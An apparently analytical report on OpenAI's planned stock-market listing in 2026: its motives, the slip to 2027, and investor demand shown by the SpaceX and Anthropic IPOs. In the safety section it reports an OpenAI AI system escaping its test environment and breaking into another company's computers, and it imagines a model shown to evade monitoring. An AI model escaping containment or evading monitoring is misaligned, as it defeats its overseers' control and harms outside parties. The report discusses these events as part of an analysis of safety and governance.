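Rolfes (2026) argued in *The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait* on 28 April that the first leading AI developer to list would set the ratio of share price to revenue that investors applied to the others. Netscape, the browser company, gave investors a similar benchmark for later internet companies when it listed at $2.9 billion in 1995 without any profits.

Netscape's example also shows why a company might prefer to go second. If investors had paid a high price for Anthropic, OpenAI's bankers could have used it to justify a high price for OpenAI. In June Rolfes saw "no scenario" in which the comparison with Anthropic would favour OpenAI, because Anthropic was about to report its first profitable quarter. Private investors then valued Anthropic at 20.5 times annualised revenue. At the same multiple, OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $25 billion would give it a value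 of only $513 billion.

Much of that gap arose because the two companies account for cloud sales differently. In July Rolfes tried subtracting 30% from Anthropic's revenue to make the figures comparable. This raises Anthropic's multiple to about 29, and at that multiple OpenAI would be worth roughly $730 billion. That is below $852 billion, but not drastically, which suggests that Rolfes had overstated the danger of listing second.

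On the day Anthropic announced its filing, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) predicted that the first company to list would gain an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centres and staff. That advantage could grow, since more computing power might lead to better products and more revenue. But OpenAI had just raised $122 billion without listing, so a few months' delay was unlikely to leave it short of money for chips.

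The desire to list before Anthropic is the motive with the most direct support, because reporters attributed it to Altman himself. Nayar, summarising the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times, wrote that Altman had been pushing for OpenAI to list first. Fortune had described the same race in January.

### Staff, early investors and Amazon's money

OpenAI's employees and early investors owned shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars on paper but had few chances to sell them. Listed shares are easy to sell, so these owners had a reason to push for an IPO. Isaac and Metz predicted on 20 May that a wave of AI listings would bring "a bonanza" to the companies' employees.

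This argument does little to explain the date. With a standard 180-day lock-up, owners in a company that listed in mid-September 2026 could not have sold until mid-March 2027, at whatever the shares were worth by then. An employee who thought AI shares were about to fall would have done better to sell privately before the IPO. OpenAI let staff do this in October 2025, and they left about a third of the available amount unsold. Rolfes reported in July that OpenAI was planning another employee sale at the $852 billion valuation, which would relieve some of the pressure. Cambridge Associates also expected investors to get their money out only gradually.

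SoftBank had a stronger interest in a listing than most employees did, because it had borrowed to buy its OpenAI shares and lenders prefer shares with a daily market price.

Amazon's contract gave OpenAI a different reason to list. OpenAI needed cash, and a listing would have released Amazon's conditional $35 billion, so a $60 billion IPO would have brought in $95 billion in total. However, the offer was open until the end of 2028, so OpenAI didn't need to hurry. Amazon's price was also fixed, so its commitment was most useful to OpenAI if the IPO price was low, which made a high valuation less important.

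### What OpenAI's executives said

Altman and Friar publicly justified an eventual IPO mainly by citing OpenAI's need for capital and the credibility of being a listed company. Altman also said it was "cool that public markets get to participate in value creation". He told an interviewer in December that OpenAI would be "very late to go public" by the standards of earlier companies, and he called it "wonderful to be a private company".

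Neither executive said that OpenAI should sell while prices were high. Their silence proves little, since executives rarely tell future buyers that their shares might be overpriced. John Graham and Campbell Harvey got more candid answers from 392 finance chiefs in a survey published in 2001. About two thirds of those whose companies had considered selling shares said that how much the market overvalued or undervalued their stock was important to the decision.

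According to reports citing unnamed sources, OpenAI was watching the stock market closely in May, so price evidently affected its planning. But any company preparing a $60 billion sale would watch the market. Nothing in these reports suggests that OpenAI's executives thought the company was worth less than investors would pay.

The CNBC journalist David Faber doubted that OpenAI had been in a hurry to list. On 26 June, Richmond (2026) reported in *OpenAI IPO May Not Be Coming Anytime Soon, Veteran Journalist Says* that Faber thought investors had assumed a 2026 listing without much evidence that the company planned one. Faber was right that OpenAI had never committed to a date, but the May reports and the draft S-1 suggest that it wanted to be able to list in 2026, even if it had not decided to.

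### Would need and opportunism look different?

A company that needs cash will often behave the same way as one that wants to exploit high share prices. Their behavior differs most when cash is short and share prices are low.

| Situation | If the company is selling because it needs cash | If the company is selling because prices are high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plenty of cash, high price | It can wait, but may sell early to be safe | It sells now |
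| Plenty of cash, low price | It waits | It waits |
| Little cash, high price | It sells now | It sells now |
| Little cash, low price | It sells anyway | It tries to borrow or cut spending instead |

In May 2026 OpenAI had plenty of cash and a high valuation. Preparing to list then is some evidence that it wanted to take advantage of that valuation, but a cautious company with large bills due in 2028 might do the same. Postponing a listing after prices fell would not reveal its motive either, because any company with plenty of cash would have good reason to wait.

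In 2010, Harry DeAngelo, Linda DeAngelo and René Stulz used a stricter test of need, asking whether listed US companies that sold more shares would have run short of cash within a year without the sale. About 63% would have, so the researchers concluded that need was the main motive and market timing a smaller one. OpenAI would not have met this test in September 2026, since it had enough money for about two years. On that evidence, price and the race with Anthropic explain Altman's preference for an early date better than an immediate need for cash does, though the need for capital explains why OpenAI wanted to list at all.

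### The case against listing in 2026

Rolfes argued in an April note that OpenAI should not expect to list until mid- to late 2027. The company had missed several monthly revenue targets, and Rolfes thought investors would want a few more quarters of good results before they trusted its spending plans. Its contract with Oracle alone would cost $60 billion a year from 2027, more than the $53 billion of net revenue that Rolfes expected OpenAI to earn that year.

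OpenAI had also missed its target of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. According to Rolfes's June note, the number peaked at 920 million in February 2026 and then fell slightly. Lipschultz reported that OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal its business was "firing on all cylinders". The missed targets may reflect OpenAI's ambitions more than its health, but after a listing, missing a target could quickly lower its share price.

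It was losing ground to rivals as well. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO*, wrote on 7 April that ChatGPT was losing consumers to Google's Gemini while Anthropic squeezed OpenAI's business sales. Rolfes's figures in June supported this:

- OpenAI's share of what companies spend on large language models had fallen from about 50% to 27% in 18 months, while Anthropic's had risen from 24% to 40%. The latest figures are partly estimates.
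- ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI services had dropped from 86.7% to 64.5% in a year.

A company can lose share of a fast-growing market and still increase its sales, and OpenAI's revenue was growing. But investors in an IPO would be paying for many years of future growth, and would want to know why a rival was getting more of it.

An autumn S-1 would have shown investors OpenAI's losses and spending just as Anthropic was expected to report an operating profit of about $559 million for the second quarter. Rolfes wrote in July that leaked audited figures showed OpenAI with an operating loss of nearly $21 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.1 billion, though much of the loss did not involve cash. OpenAI also paid Microsoft $17.2 billion that year. In the first quarter of 2026, it spent $2.22 for every dollar of revenue, excluding pay in shares.

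A 2027 S-1 would still contain the 2025 losses, but investors would pay more attention to the newer results. If OpenAI expected those results to be much better, it had a good reason to wait. Once listed, it would also have to report every quarter, which Lipschultz warned can lead companies to favour products that make money over open-ended research.

The Week cited a CNBC warning that cheap models from Chinese developers and smaller Western companies could undermine OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations before either company listed. If OpenAI's executives shared that fear, they had a reason to list early. But the S-1 had to be public before the roadshow, so OpenAI could have sold shares at a high price only if investors were still willing to pay it after seeing the company's losses.

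## Why did the listing slip to 2027?

OpenAI probably gave up on an autumn 2026 listing because Sam Altman wanted a $1 trillion valuation and the company's advisers doubted that investors would pay it. Altman later gave safety as the reason, which may explain why OpenAI did not revive the plan in September. But the company was already leaning toward 2027 in June, when news reports gave other reasons.

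### How the date moved

On 25 June, 17 days after OpenAI announced its draft S-1, The New York Times reported that the company was inclined to wait until 2027. Hashmag.gr's Greek version of the story, *Το OpenAI τείνει να καθυστερεί την IPO μέχρι το επόμενο έτος*, attributes it to three people involved in the discussions. Advisers had offered executives a choice between listing in 2027 at $1 trillion and listing sooner at a lower valuation. According to Quartz's (2026) summary of the report, Altman replied that lowering the $1 trillion target was a nonstarter.

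On the same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was considering a 2027 listing because technology shares had been volatile, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026). CNBC reported that OpenAI had not set a date or met with IPO investors. Dina's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (2026) says SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% because its investors had bet on an early OpenAI listing.

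On 19 August Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027". She said it could still list in 2026 if "our business continues to inflect", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026), which summarised a CNBC report based on unnamed sources. She also told them not to worry if Anthropic listed first.

Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in an interview with Fortune on 11 September, saying "I would say not 2026" when pressed on the year (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He thought it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of everything happening with safety. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, noted that this was the first on-the-record confirmation and that OpenAI still had not published a target date.

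Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at a conference on 4 November that he believed the company would be ready in 2027, and said yes when asked whether it could list that year (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). On 1 December the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now expected to list in the first half of 2027 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*). This narrowed the date but did not move it back, because Altman had ruled out 2026 eleven weeks earlier. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) nevertheless presented it as a delay.

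In September, Stan (2026) pointed out in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* that the listing date had been 2027 for months, while the explanation had changed from valuation to readiness to safety. Stan wrongly placed Friar's staff meeting before the June reports, but the main point still holds because Friar had been telling associates since October 2025 to expect a 2027 listing.

### Did Altman hold out for a higher price?

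A $1 trillion valuation would have been 17% above OpenAI's $852 billion valuation after its March round. The New York Times compared it with the $730 billion pre-money valuation, which makes the increase look larger, at 37%.

Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, argued in July that a company which expects investors to value it at $1 trillion goes ahead and sells, so OpenAI's decision to wait showed that its executives expected less. That is a reasonable inference about what the executives believed, but their decision is weak evidence of what investors would have paid. OpenAI had not yet met any investors, so the executives relied on their advisers' estimate.

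Rolfes also thought that price was the only open question, because the Musk lawsuit was over, the banks were ready and the filing was "complete". "Complete" is too strong, because OpenAI had submitted only a draft, and on 25 June it may not yet have received the SEC's first comments.

The refusal to accept a lower valuation is a little puzzling, because the money at stake was small for a company of this size. If OpenAI had raised $60 billion at its March valuation instead of at $1 trillion, it would have sold less than an additional 1% of the company, worth roughly $9 billion. Altman may have cared more about how a lower price would look, especially if Anthropic then listed at a higher one. Rolfes also warned that waiting could leave OpenAI facing the same choice a year later, with larger losses and an older valuation.

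Price is a less convincing explanation for what happened in September. That month OpenAI sought private funding at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, so its executives evidently hoped the company was already worth much more than Altman's target. They also still had time to list in 2026. Accounts through June would have stayed recent enough for an S-1 until about 12 November, and a public filing in early October would have left room for a two-week roadshow.

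OpenAI asked for $1.4 trillion but later cut the target when investors held back. Its executives might have thought that a few large funds would pay more than the public would. If so, price could also have been a factor in September, although Altman did not mention it.

### Were the finances ready?

By spring, Friar was arguing that OpenAI needed more time before listing because of the scale of its spending commitments and the burden of reporting as a public company, according to Rolfes. Some employees also doubted that its finances were strong enough, and were surprised to learn in January that it planned to list by the end of the year, two people told The New York Times. The newspaper reported in June that growing losses were one reason for considering a delay, according to Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?*. The Decoder added that the number of ChatGPT users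 had stopped growing.

Waiting did improve part of what OpenAI could show investors. Rolfes wrote in July that a delay would give business revenue time to catch up with consumer revenue, which OpenAI expected by the end of the year. By 4 November, according to Brockman, businesses provided most of the company's revenue.

OpenAI burned about 61 cents of cash for every dollar of revenue in 2025, and it expects to burn $1.29 per dollar in 2026. If it lists after about mid-February 2027, its S-1 will have to include audited accounts for 2026, which will show higher revenue but a heavier drain on cash. Friar could not have known this in the spring, when the forecast burn for 2026 was little more than half as large.

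Weak finances do not explain why the plan changed in late June. OpenAI's losses and spending promises were much the same on 25 June as on 8 June, when it announced its filing. The explanation also fits poorly with Friar's remark in August that a 2026 listing depended on growth. She told staff that annualised revenue had risen 35% so far that quarter. The increase reached 70% by the end of September, but OpenAI still did not list.

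She may have meant the remark mainly as encouragement. Her reported doubts were partly about whether OpenAI could close its books on time and produce forecasts that analysts would trust, and fast growth does not prove that it can.

### Did volatile markets cause the delay?

Market swings fit the June timing best. Technology shares had been dragging down stock indices for several weeks, and SpaceX's shares had fallen well below their peak after its record IPO that month. Two people told The New York Times that, in the week before its report, OpenAI's advisers had warned that individual investors might not be very enthusiastic about OpenAI's shares either. Their enthusiasm mattered because Friar had promised to reserve some of OpenAI's IPO for them.

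This explanation is hard to separate from price, since a falling market lowers what investors will pay. But volatility adds a separate risk, because up to a month can pass between a company publishing its accounts and selling its shares. If the market drops in between, the company has to accept a lower price or withdraw after its S-1 is public. A company that refuses a valuation below $1 trillion is more likely to have to withdraw.

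Markets were still unsettled in September. Ma reported that the war with Iran had escalated again and oil prices were rising. So the same reason could have applied when Altman ruled out 2026. But Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in its IPO in November, so investors were still willing to buy into at least some large listings. OpenAI had let its own timetable lapse, so it could not have done the same at short notice, and nobody could have known in June how the autumn would turn out. There was no particular reason to expect calmer markets in 2027.

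### Was safety the real reason?

Altman had worried about how shareholders might limit his decisions long before he talked to Fortune in 2026. In June 2023 he said OpenAI would not go public because he might have to make "a very strange decision" that investors would disagree with (Shin, 2023, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now*).

He could also point to recent events, including one in July, when OpenAI's AI system escaped from its test environment during an evaluation and got into another company's computers. Altman called this OpenAI's biggest wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. That month Altman told TIME that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum", ThePrint reported.

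Public concern rose sharply in the week of the Fortune interview. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused both that company and OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, of acting irresponsibly. The same week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow its most advanced work.

However, OpenAI was already leaning toward 2027 about a month before the July incident, so the incident cannot have caused that. Friar's remarks at the staff meeting also weaken the safety explanation, because she spoke one day after OpenAI announced the training pause, and the only condition she reportedly set for a 2026 listing was about the business. Less than four weeks later, Altman ruled out 2026. Either the two executives saw the matter differently, or Coxon's resignation and the reaction to it changed Altman's mind.

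Anthropic's behaviour is evidence that safety fears need not prevent a listing. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers must improve AI models more slowly. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, thought that Altman's decision to delay put pressure on Amodei to do the same. Anthropic went public two months later anyway. Listing may have been a mistake, but Amodei evidently thought a company could go public and still slow down.

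It is also unclear why the first half of 2027 would be safer. Altman said OpenAI would list when the business was ready and the time was right for society, and neither condition has an obvious test. If public shareholders would make it harder to pause training in October 2026, they would probably also make it harder in May 2027, when the models will be more capable.

Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether it was easier to talk about future catastrophes than present concerns. There is some reason to suspect this, because saying that safety comes first makes OpenAI look responsible, while saying that investors might not pay enough would hurt its next fundraising round. Even if Altman cited safety publicly for that reason, it may also have influenced his decision.

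### Can all four explanations be true?

The four explanations can all be true, because OpenAI made or considered several decisions at different times. The table compares the evidence for each. "Reported" means that a news organisation or analyst attributed the reason to OpenAI, its executives or its advisers. "Plausible" means that the reason fits the circumstances but none has attributed it to them.

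| Decision | Price | Finances | Market swings | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friar's preference for 2027, from October 2025 | No sign | Reported | No sign | No sign |
| Leaning toward delay, June 2026 | Reported | Reported | Reported | No sign |
| Ruling out 2026, September 2026 | Plausible | Reported | Plausible | Reported |

The only evidence that finances played a part in September is Altman's comment about the business being ready, which is weak evidence. For June, the reports about price are the most specific, because they describe a choice advisers gave Altman and his answer. Falling markets made his target harder to reach, and Friar's doubts gave him another reason to wait.

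Altman expected running a public company to be "really annoying" in some ways (Rogelberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says he's '0%' excited to be CEO*). His reluctance was probably a minor influence on the delay, since he still pushed for a listing in the spring.

### Would public shareholders make it harder to pause?

Altman told Fortune that OpenAI has to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". He thinks it should not train or release a model without a credible safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The safety case would have to show that people can control and monitor the model and that it does what they intend.

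Public shareholders could not directly replace directors who paused training, because the nonprofit appoints the whole board, but they could sell their shares. A one-day fall of 10% from a valuation of $852 billion would reduce the company's value on paper by $85 billion, whereas a private company's valuation usually changes only when someone buys its shares.

OpenAI pays staff partly in shares, so at a lower share price it would have to issue more of them to give the same pay. It would also have to give up a larger part of the company to raise the capital it still needs. Altman told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that he would have no problem standing up to investors if he had to pause or stop development. But doing so would not reduce the cost of raising capital in the next share sale.

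Private investors can also apply pressure, sometimes more directly. SoftBank and Amazon both attached conditions to large parts of their investments, which someone buying a few shares on an exchange can't do. By staying private, OpenAI avoids having many small shareholders but remains dependent on a few powerful investors.

Altman also hinted at a pact among leading developers to slow down together. Such a pact would reduce the conflict with either kind of shareholder. If OpenAI pauses alone, its customers may move to a competitor with a better model, but they have less reason to leave if every competitor pauses too.

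#### Quarterly results

OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that quarterly reporting would affect a decision to withhold a model more than a decision to pause training briefly. The two-week pause it announced in August fell in a quarter when revenue grew by almost 50%, and customers could keep using the existing models during it.

Annualised revenue stopped growing after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, though the poor reception of GPT-6.2 may have mattered more. A listed OpenAI would have had to report the weak quarter publicly early in 2027, and analysts would have asked whether the next model would be late. Expecting that question might tempt an executive to release a model with doubtful test results.

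Being privately owned differs less from being publicly listed than it appears to, because OpenAI's investors already receive financial updates and newspapers published the flat revenue figures within weeks.

#### Lawsuits

Listing would also expose OpenAI to more lawsuits from shareholders. People who buy shares in an IPO can sue if the S-1 contains an important false or misleading statement, and they do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. People who buy on the exchange later usually have to prove that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

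Suppose OpenAI is a listed company and announces in October that it will release a new model in December. In November, tests show that the model can evade monitoring, so OpenAI withholds it and the share price falls. Investors who bought shares in October sue. If the executives believed what they said in October, the suit should fail, because changing the plan later doesn't make the announcement a lie. If they had already seen bad test results when they made the announcement and kept quiet, the investors would have a much better case.

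The legal danger comes mainly from promising a release while hiding doubts about it. A company could reduce the risk by promising less, but even a weak lawsuit costs money and takes up executives' time. Plaintiffs can also obtain internal documents, so cautious lawyers might encourage staff to put fewer of their safety worries in writing. That could do more harm than the lawsuits, because problems that researchers don't write down are harder for others to find and fix.

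A shareholder could also sue over the pause itself, arguing that the directors had neglected investors' financial interests. Delaware's condition that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions gives OpenAI a good defence. If that rule works as intended, a listing should have little effect on decisions to pause. Altman's argument for staying private therefore assumes that financial pressure can influence these decisions despite the rule. That is plausible if the directors know the company will soon need more money, but they would know this whether or not it was listed.

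### Could a listing make OpenAI safer?

A listing would force OpenAI to disclose more information. IPO buyers can sue over mistakes in the S-1, so the company's lawyers would want evidence for any claim about how carefully it tests its models. Such claims get much less checking when a private company makes them in a blog post.

Altman told Fortune that AI companies should report and investigate serious accidents more openly. Regular reports to shareholders would be one way to do that, but they are written for readers interested in profits. An accident that harms another company but costs OpenAI little might get one sentence or no mention.

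The S-1 could also show how expensive it would be for OpenAI to pause training. Rolfes expected it to reveal "take-or-pay" terms, under which a customer pays for capacity even if it does not use it. If most of OpenAI's computing contracts work this way, a long pause would save very little money, and outsiders would know that the company was under heavy pressure to resume. Pausing would be more realistic if OpenAI could cancel or resell the capacity.

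A listing might make it easier for employees to speak up, because US law protects staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. If OpenAI told investors that it tested every model for dangerous abilities, an engineer who knew it had skipped the tests could report this to the SEC as misleading investors, without having to persuade anyone that a model was dangerous.

OpenAI is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its shareholders can also sue its directors for neglecting its public purpose. While the company is private, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of it, which was worth about $17 billion at the March valuation. Once its shares trade on an exchange, $2 million worth is enough. An investor with that much stock who thought OpenAI was rushing out unsafe models could then sue, although courts are usually reluctant to second-guess directors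 who have made an informed decision.

The share price might also encourage caution. If OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems again, the share price could fall the same day, and executives who own shares would lose money. But they would also have a stronger motive to keep an accident secret. Public markets are therefore most useful for safety when outsiders can find out about accidents without relying on the company to admit them.

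A company can allow that kind of scrutiny without listing. On 12 September Anthropic promised independent evaluators permanent access at the same level as its own employees. They could examine a model before its release, while a shareholder would have to wait for the next report and might learn only that the company considers its testing adequate. OpenAI could make the same promise while it is still private, which would also help outsiders judge whether it is using the extra months for safety.

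## Was investor demand still there in the second half of 2026?

Investors had plenty of money for new technology shares in the second half of 2026, but OpenAI could not raise as much as it wanted. SpaceX in June and Anthropic in November together raised $179 billion in the two largest IPOs on record. OpenAI had put off its own listing, and in September it set out to raise $30 billion privately. By the start of December it had secured about $11 billion.

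In May, commentators warned that the IPO window might close before OpenAI listed. The two listings are good evidence that it stayed open for some companies. OpenAI's private round is the closest to a direct test of demand for its own shares, although private and public-market investors may want different things.

### SpaceX's listing

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket, internet and AI company, sold 555.6 million shares at $135 each on 11 June and raised $75 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *After raising record $75B in IPO, Elon Musk’s SpaceX pops 20%* (2026). Investors had ordered more than $250 billion of shares, according to Reuters' *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe* (2026). That figure probably overstates demand, because large investors often order more shares than they want when they expect to receive only some of them. But even half of it would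 have been well above the $75 billion raised.

SpaceX's shares closed their first day of trading 19% above the IPO price, at about $161, which valued the company at $2.1 trillion. Buyers in the IPO gained from that rise at SpaceX's expense, because the company would have raised about $17 billion more if it had sold all its IPO shares at $161.

#### The over-allotment option

SpaceX's banks also sold more shares than the original offering by using an over-allotment option, or "greenshoe", which most US IPOs have. It lets the banks buy extra shares from the company at the IPO price and helps them steady the share price in the first weeks of trading.

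Suppose a company offers 100 shares at $10. The banks sell investors 115 shares, so they owe 15 more than the company has issued. What they do next depends on the market price:

- If the price rises to $12, buying 15 shares in the market would cost the banks $2 a share more than they received. They use the option instead and buy 15 new shares from the company at the IPO price. The company raises 15% more money.
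- If the price falls to $8, the banks buy the 15 shares in the market, which is cheaper. Their buying helps to support the price, and the company issues only the original 100 shares.

SpaceX's banks fully used their option to buy 83.3 million extra shares, equal to 15% of the original offering. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives the final total as $85.7 billion, slightly less than the $86.2 billion you get by multiplying the number of shares by the price. Banks normally use this option whenever the shares trade above the IPO price, so its full use adds little evidence of demand beyond the share price itself.

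#### Up 67%, then down by half

SpaceX's shares kept rising to more than $225, then fell. By 5 August they had dropped below the IPO price (Brown, 2026, *SpaceX shares priced at $135 in June's record-breaking IPO*). A lock-up was due to expire the next day, which could more than quadruple the number of shares available to trade. By 4 September the price was more than 50% below its peak (Holloway, 2026, *SpaceX IPO Share Price Slumps Over 50% From Its Peak*). It had partly recovered by 19 November, when ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put SpaceX's market value at about $1.95 trillion.

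| Date in 2026 | Share price | Compared with the IPO price | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 June | $135 | The same | SiliconANGLE |
| 12 June, close | About $161 | 19% higher | SiliconANGLE |
| Peak | Above $225 | At least 67% higher | Brown |
| 5 August | Below $135 | Lower | Brown |
| 4 September | About $113 or less | At least 16% lower | Calculated from Holloway |
| 19 November | About $149 | About 10% higher | Calculated from ABC News |

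The last price assumes that the number of SpaceX shares had hardly changed since June.

Scarcity may explain part of the early rise. SpaceX sold only about 5% of itself in the IPO, so eager buyers were competing for few shares, as Ed Yardeni had feared. Many more shares could be sold once the lock-up ended. The end of the lock-up can't have caused the whole fall, because the price was already below $135 before then, though some investors may have sold early to avoid the rush of selling.

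The warnings in May look partly right in SpaceX's case. Investors who bought near the peak lost half their money in under three months, but those who bought at the IPO price were ahead again by November. If OpenAI had listed in mid-September, as the May reports suggested it might, its roadshow would have coincided with SpaceX's slump, and its bankers would have had to explain why another huge, expensive company would do better.

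SpaceX's share price is a poor guide to what investors would have paid for OpenAI's shares. SpaceX has a rocket business and Musk's following, and its price could fall for reasons unrelated to AI. But its IPO suggests that having little control need not deter investors, which matters for OpenAI because its nonprofit chooses all its directors. Musk kept 82.4% of SpaceX's votes after the sale, so the buyers had almost no say in running the company, yet they ordered far more shares than were available.

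### The October fall

Technology shares peaked on 6 October, when the Nasdaq closed at a record, and fell sharply at the end of the month. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reported that Alphabet's shares fell 12% on 29 October after the company published its results. The Nasdaq fell 2.9% the next day, leaving it 7.8% below its record.

Investors had started to doubt that the big cloud companies would earn enough from their spending on data centres and chips, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), from the hedge fund site HedgeCo.Net. Several large technology companies also reported or forecast less capital spending than analysts had expected, which was bad news for the suppliers whose sales depend on that spending.

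Anthropic published its IPO filing on 26 October, the Monday of the same week. The timing fits American Bazaar's prediction in May that AI shares would fall once the AI companies had to show investors their accounts, but the filing probably didn't cause the fall. HedgeCo.Net's account of the fall concerns the cloud companies' spending rather than Anthropic's figures. If the filing had frightened investors away from AI, Anthropic should have struggled to sell shares three weeks later.

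### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic instead increased the size of its IPO, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion. The banks used their full over-allotment option to buy another 147 million shares, again exactly 15% of the original offering, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this (Anthropic, 2026), and the remaining $2 billion or so went to existing shareholders who sold shares.

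Seven chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares directly from Anthropic at the same $83. They were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Altogether the shares sold for $119.5 billion, almost as much as OpenAI's March round.

OpenAI got 90% of its money from three companies that do business with it. Anthropic got only 22% of its total from chip and cloud companies, and the rest came from its public offering. The demand for Anthropic's shares is therefore much harder to dismiss as suppliers financing purchases of their own products.

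Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the IPO for individual investors. If they took the full 20%, they bought almost $19 billion of shares, about six times what the banks' clients put into OpenAI in March.

#### The first day

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the IPO price, then fell 13% to close at $97.17, still 17% above it. They finished above the IPO price even though US share indices hit seven-month lows that day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

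| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First day of trading | 12 June | 19 November |
| IPO price | $135 | $83 |
| Raised before the over-allotment | $75 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Raised in total in the IPO | $85.7 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Share of the company sold in the IPO | About 5% | About 6% |
| Value at the IPO price | About $1.77 trillion | About $1.5 trillion |
| First-day gain | 19% | 17% |
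| Value at the first day's close | $2.1 trillion | About $1.75 trillion |

ABC News, carrying an Associated Press report, valued Anthropic at $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, while Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gave $1.3 trillion for almost the same share price. The two must have counted different numbers of shares, about 18 billion and 13.4 billion respectively. The higher count gives $1.5 trillion at the IPO price, as the Financial Times reported, so the lower one probably left out some classes of stock or shares owed to staff.

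That $1.5 trillion disappointed some. Bankers and investors had first expected about $2 trillion, according to the Financial Times report that Faisal summarised. The market valued Anthropic at $2 trillion for a few hours on the first day, but an opening price reflects demand from a limited number of traders for a limited number of shares, so Anthropic could not necessarily have sold $93.5 billion of stock at that price.

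#### Was there enough money?

In the spring, some people on Wall Street worried that investors could not afford all the new shares from SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI, worth $200 billion to $240 billion by one estimate. SpaceX and Anthropic alone raised $179 billion. In July the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion, the third-largest IPO ever by money raised, according to ABC News. Investors therefore put about $206 billion into SpaceX, Anthropic and SK Hynix in just over five months, more than four times what all US IPOs raised in 2025.

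Investors may have sold other shares to pay for the new ones, which would help explain why indices were so low when Anthropic listed. But Anthropic's IPO was worth only about 0.1% of all listed US shares, so it can hardly have caused a seven-month low on its own.

Funds that follow the S&P 500, the largest source of forced buying, do not explain the first-day gains either, because neither SpaceX nor Anthropic had joined that index by 20 November. Funds that follow other indices may have bought some shares, and traders may have bought in the hope of selling to index funds later.

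By early December, Anthropic had been listed for only about two weeks. SpaceX had a slightly better first day than Anthropic but fell below its IPO price within eight weeks. Anthropic's banks also used their whole over-allotment option, so they no longer need to buy shares in the market if the price falls, as EconoTimes pointed out on 20 November. Anthropic's existing shareholders presumably have a lock-up too, and its expiry will be a better test of demand.

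Anthropic's success shows that a company could still go public in November, even with the wider market falling. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI could have done the same. Anthropic had positive cash flow, which OpenAI did not, and higher revenue. Investors who bought Anthropic's shares for those reasons had no particular reason to want OpenAI's.

### OpenAI's private round

Investors approached OpenAI about a new round in mid-September, a few days after Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, and offered to invest at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*. OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round* described the talks as early and also gave a possible valuation of $1.2 trillion or more.

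| Date in 2026 | Amount sought | Valuation | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-September | Not reported | $1.2 trillion, offered by investors | Dina |
| Later in September | $30 billion | At least $1.4 trillion | Faisal |
| 22 October | Up to $30 billion | $1.25 trillion | Dina |
| 30 October | About $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | Dina |
| 1 December | Up to $20 billion, with about $11 billion secured | $1.25 trillion | Faisal |

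The October fall in technology shares explains the second cut, from $30 billion to $20 billion, better than it explains the lower valuation. The Financial Times reported that some investors reduced their commitments as AI shares sold off. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, dates the lower valuation to 22 October, before the worst week for the shares. According to the Financial Times, some investors had already objected to a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

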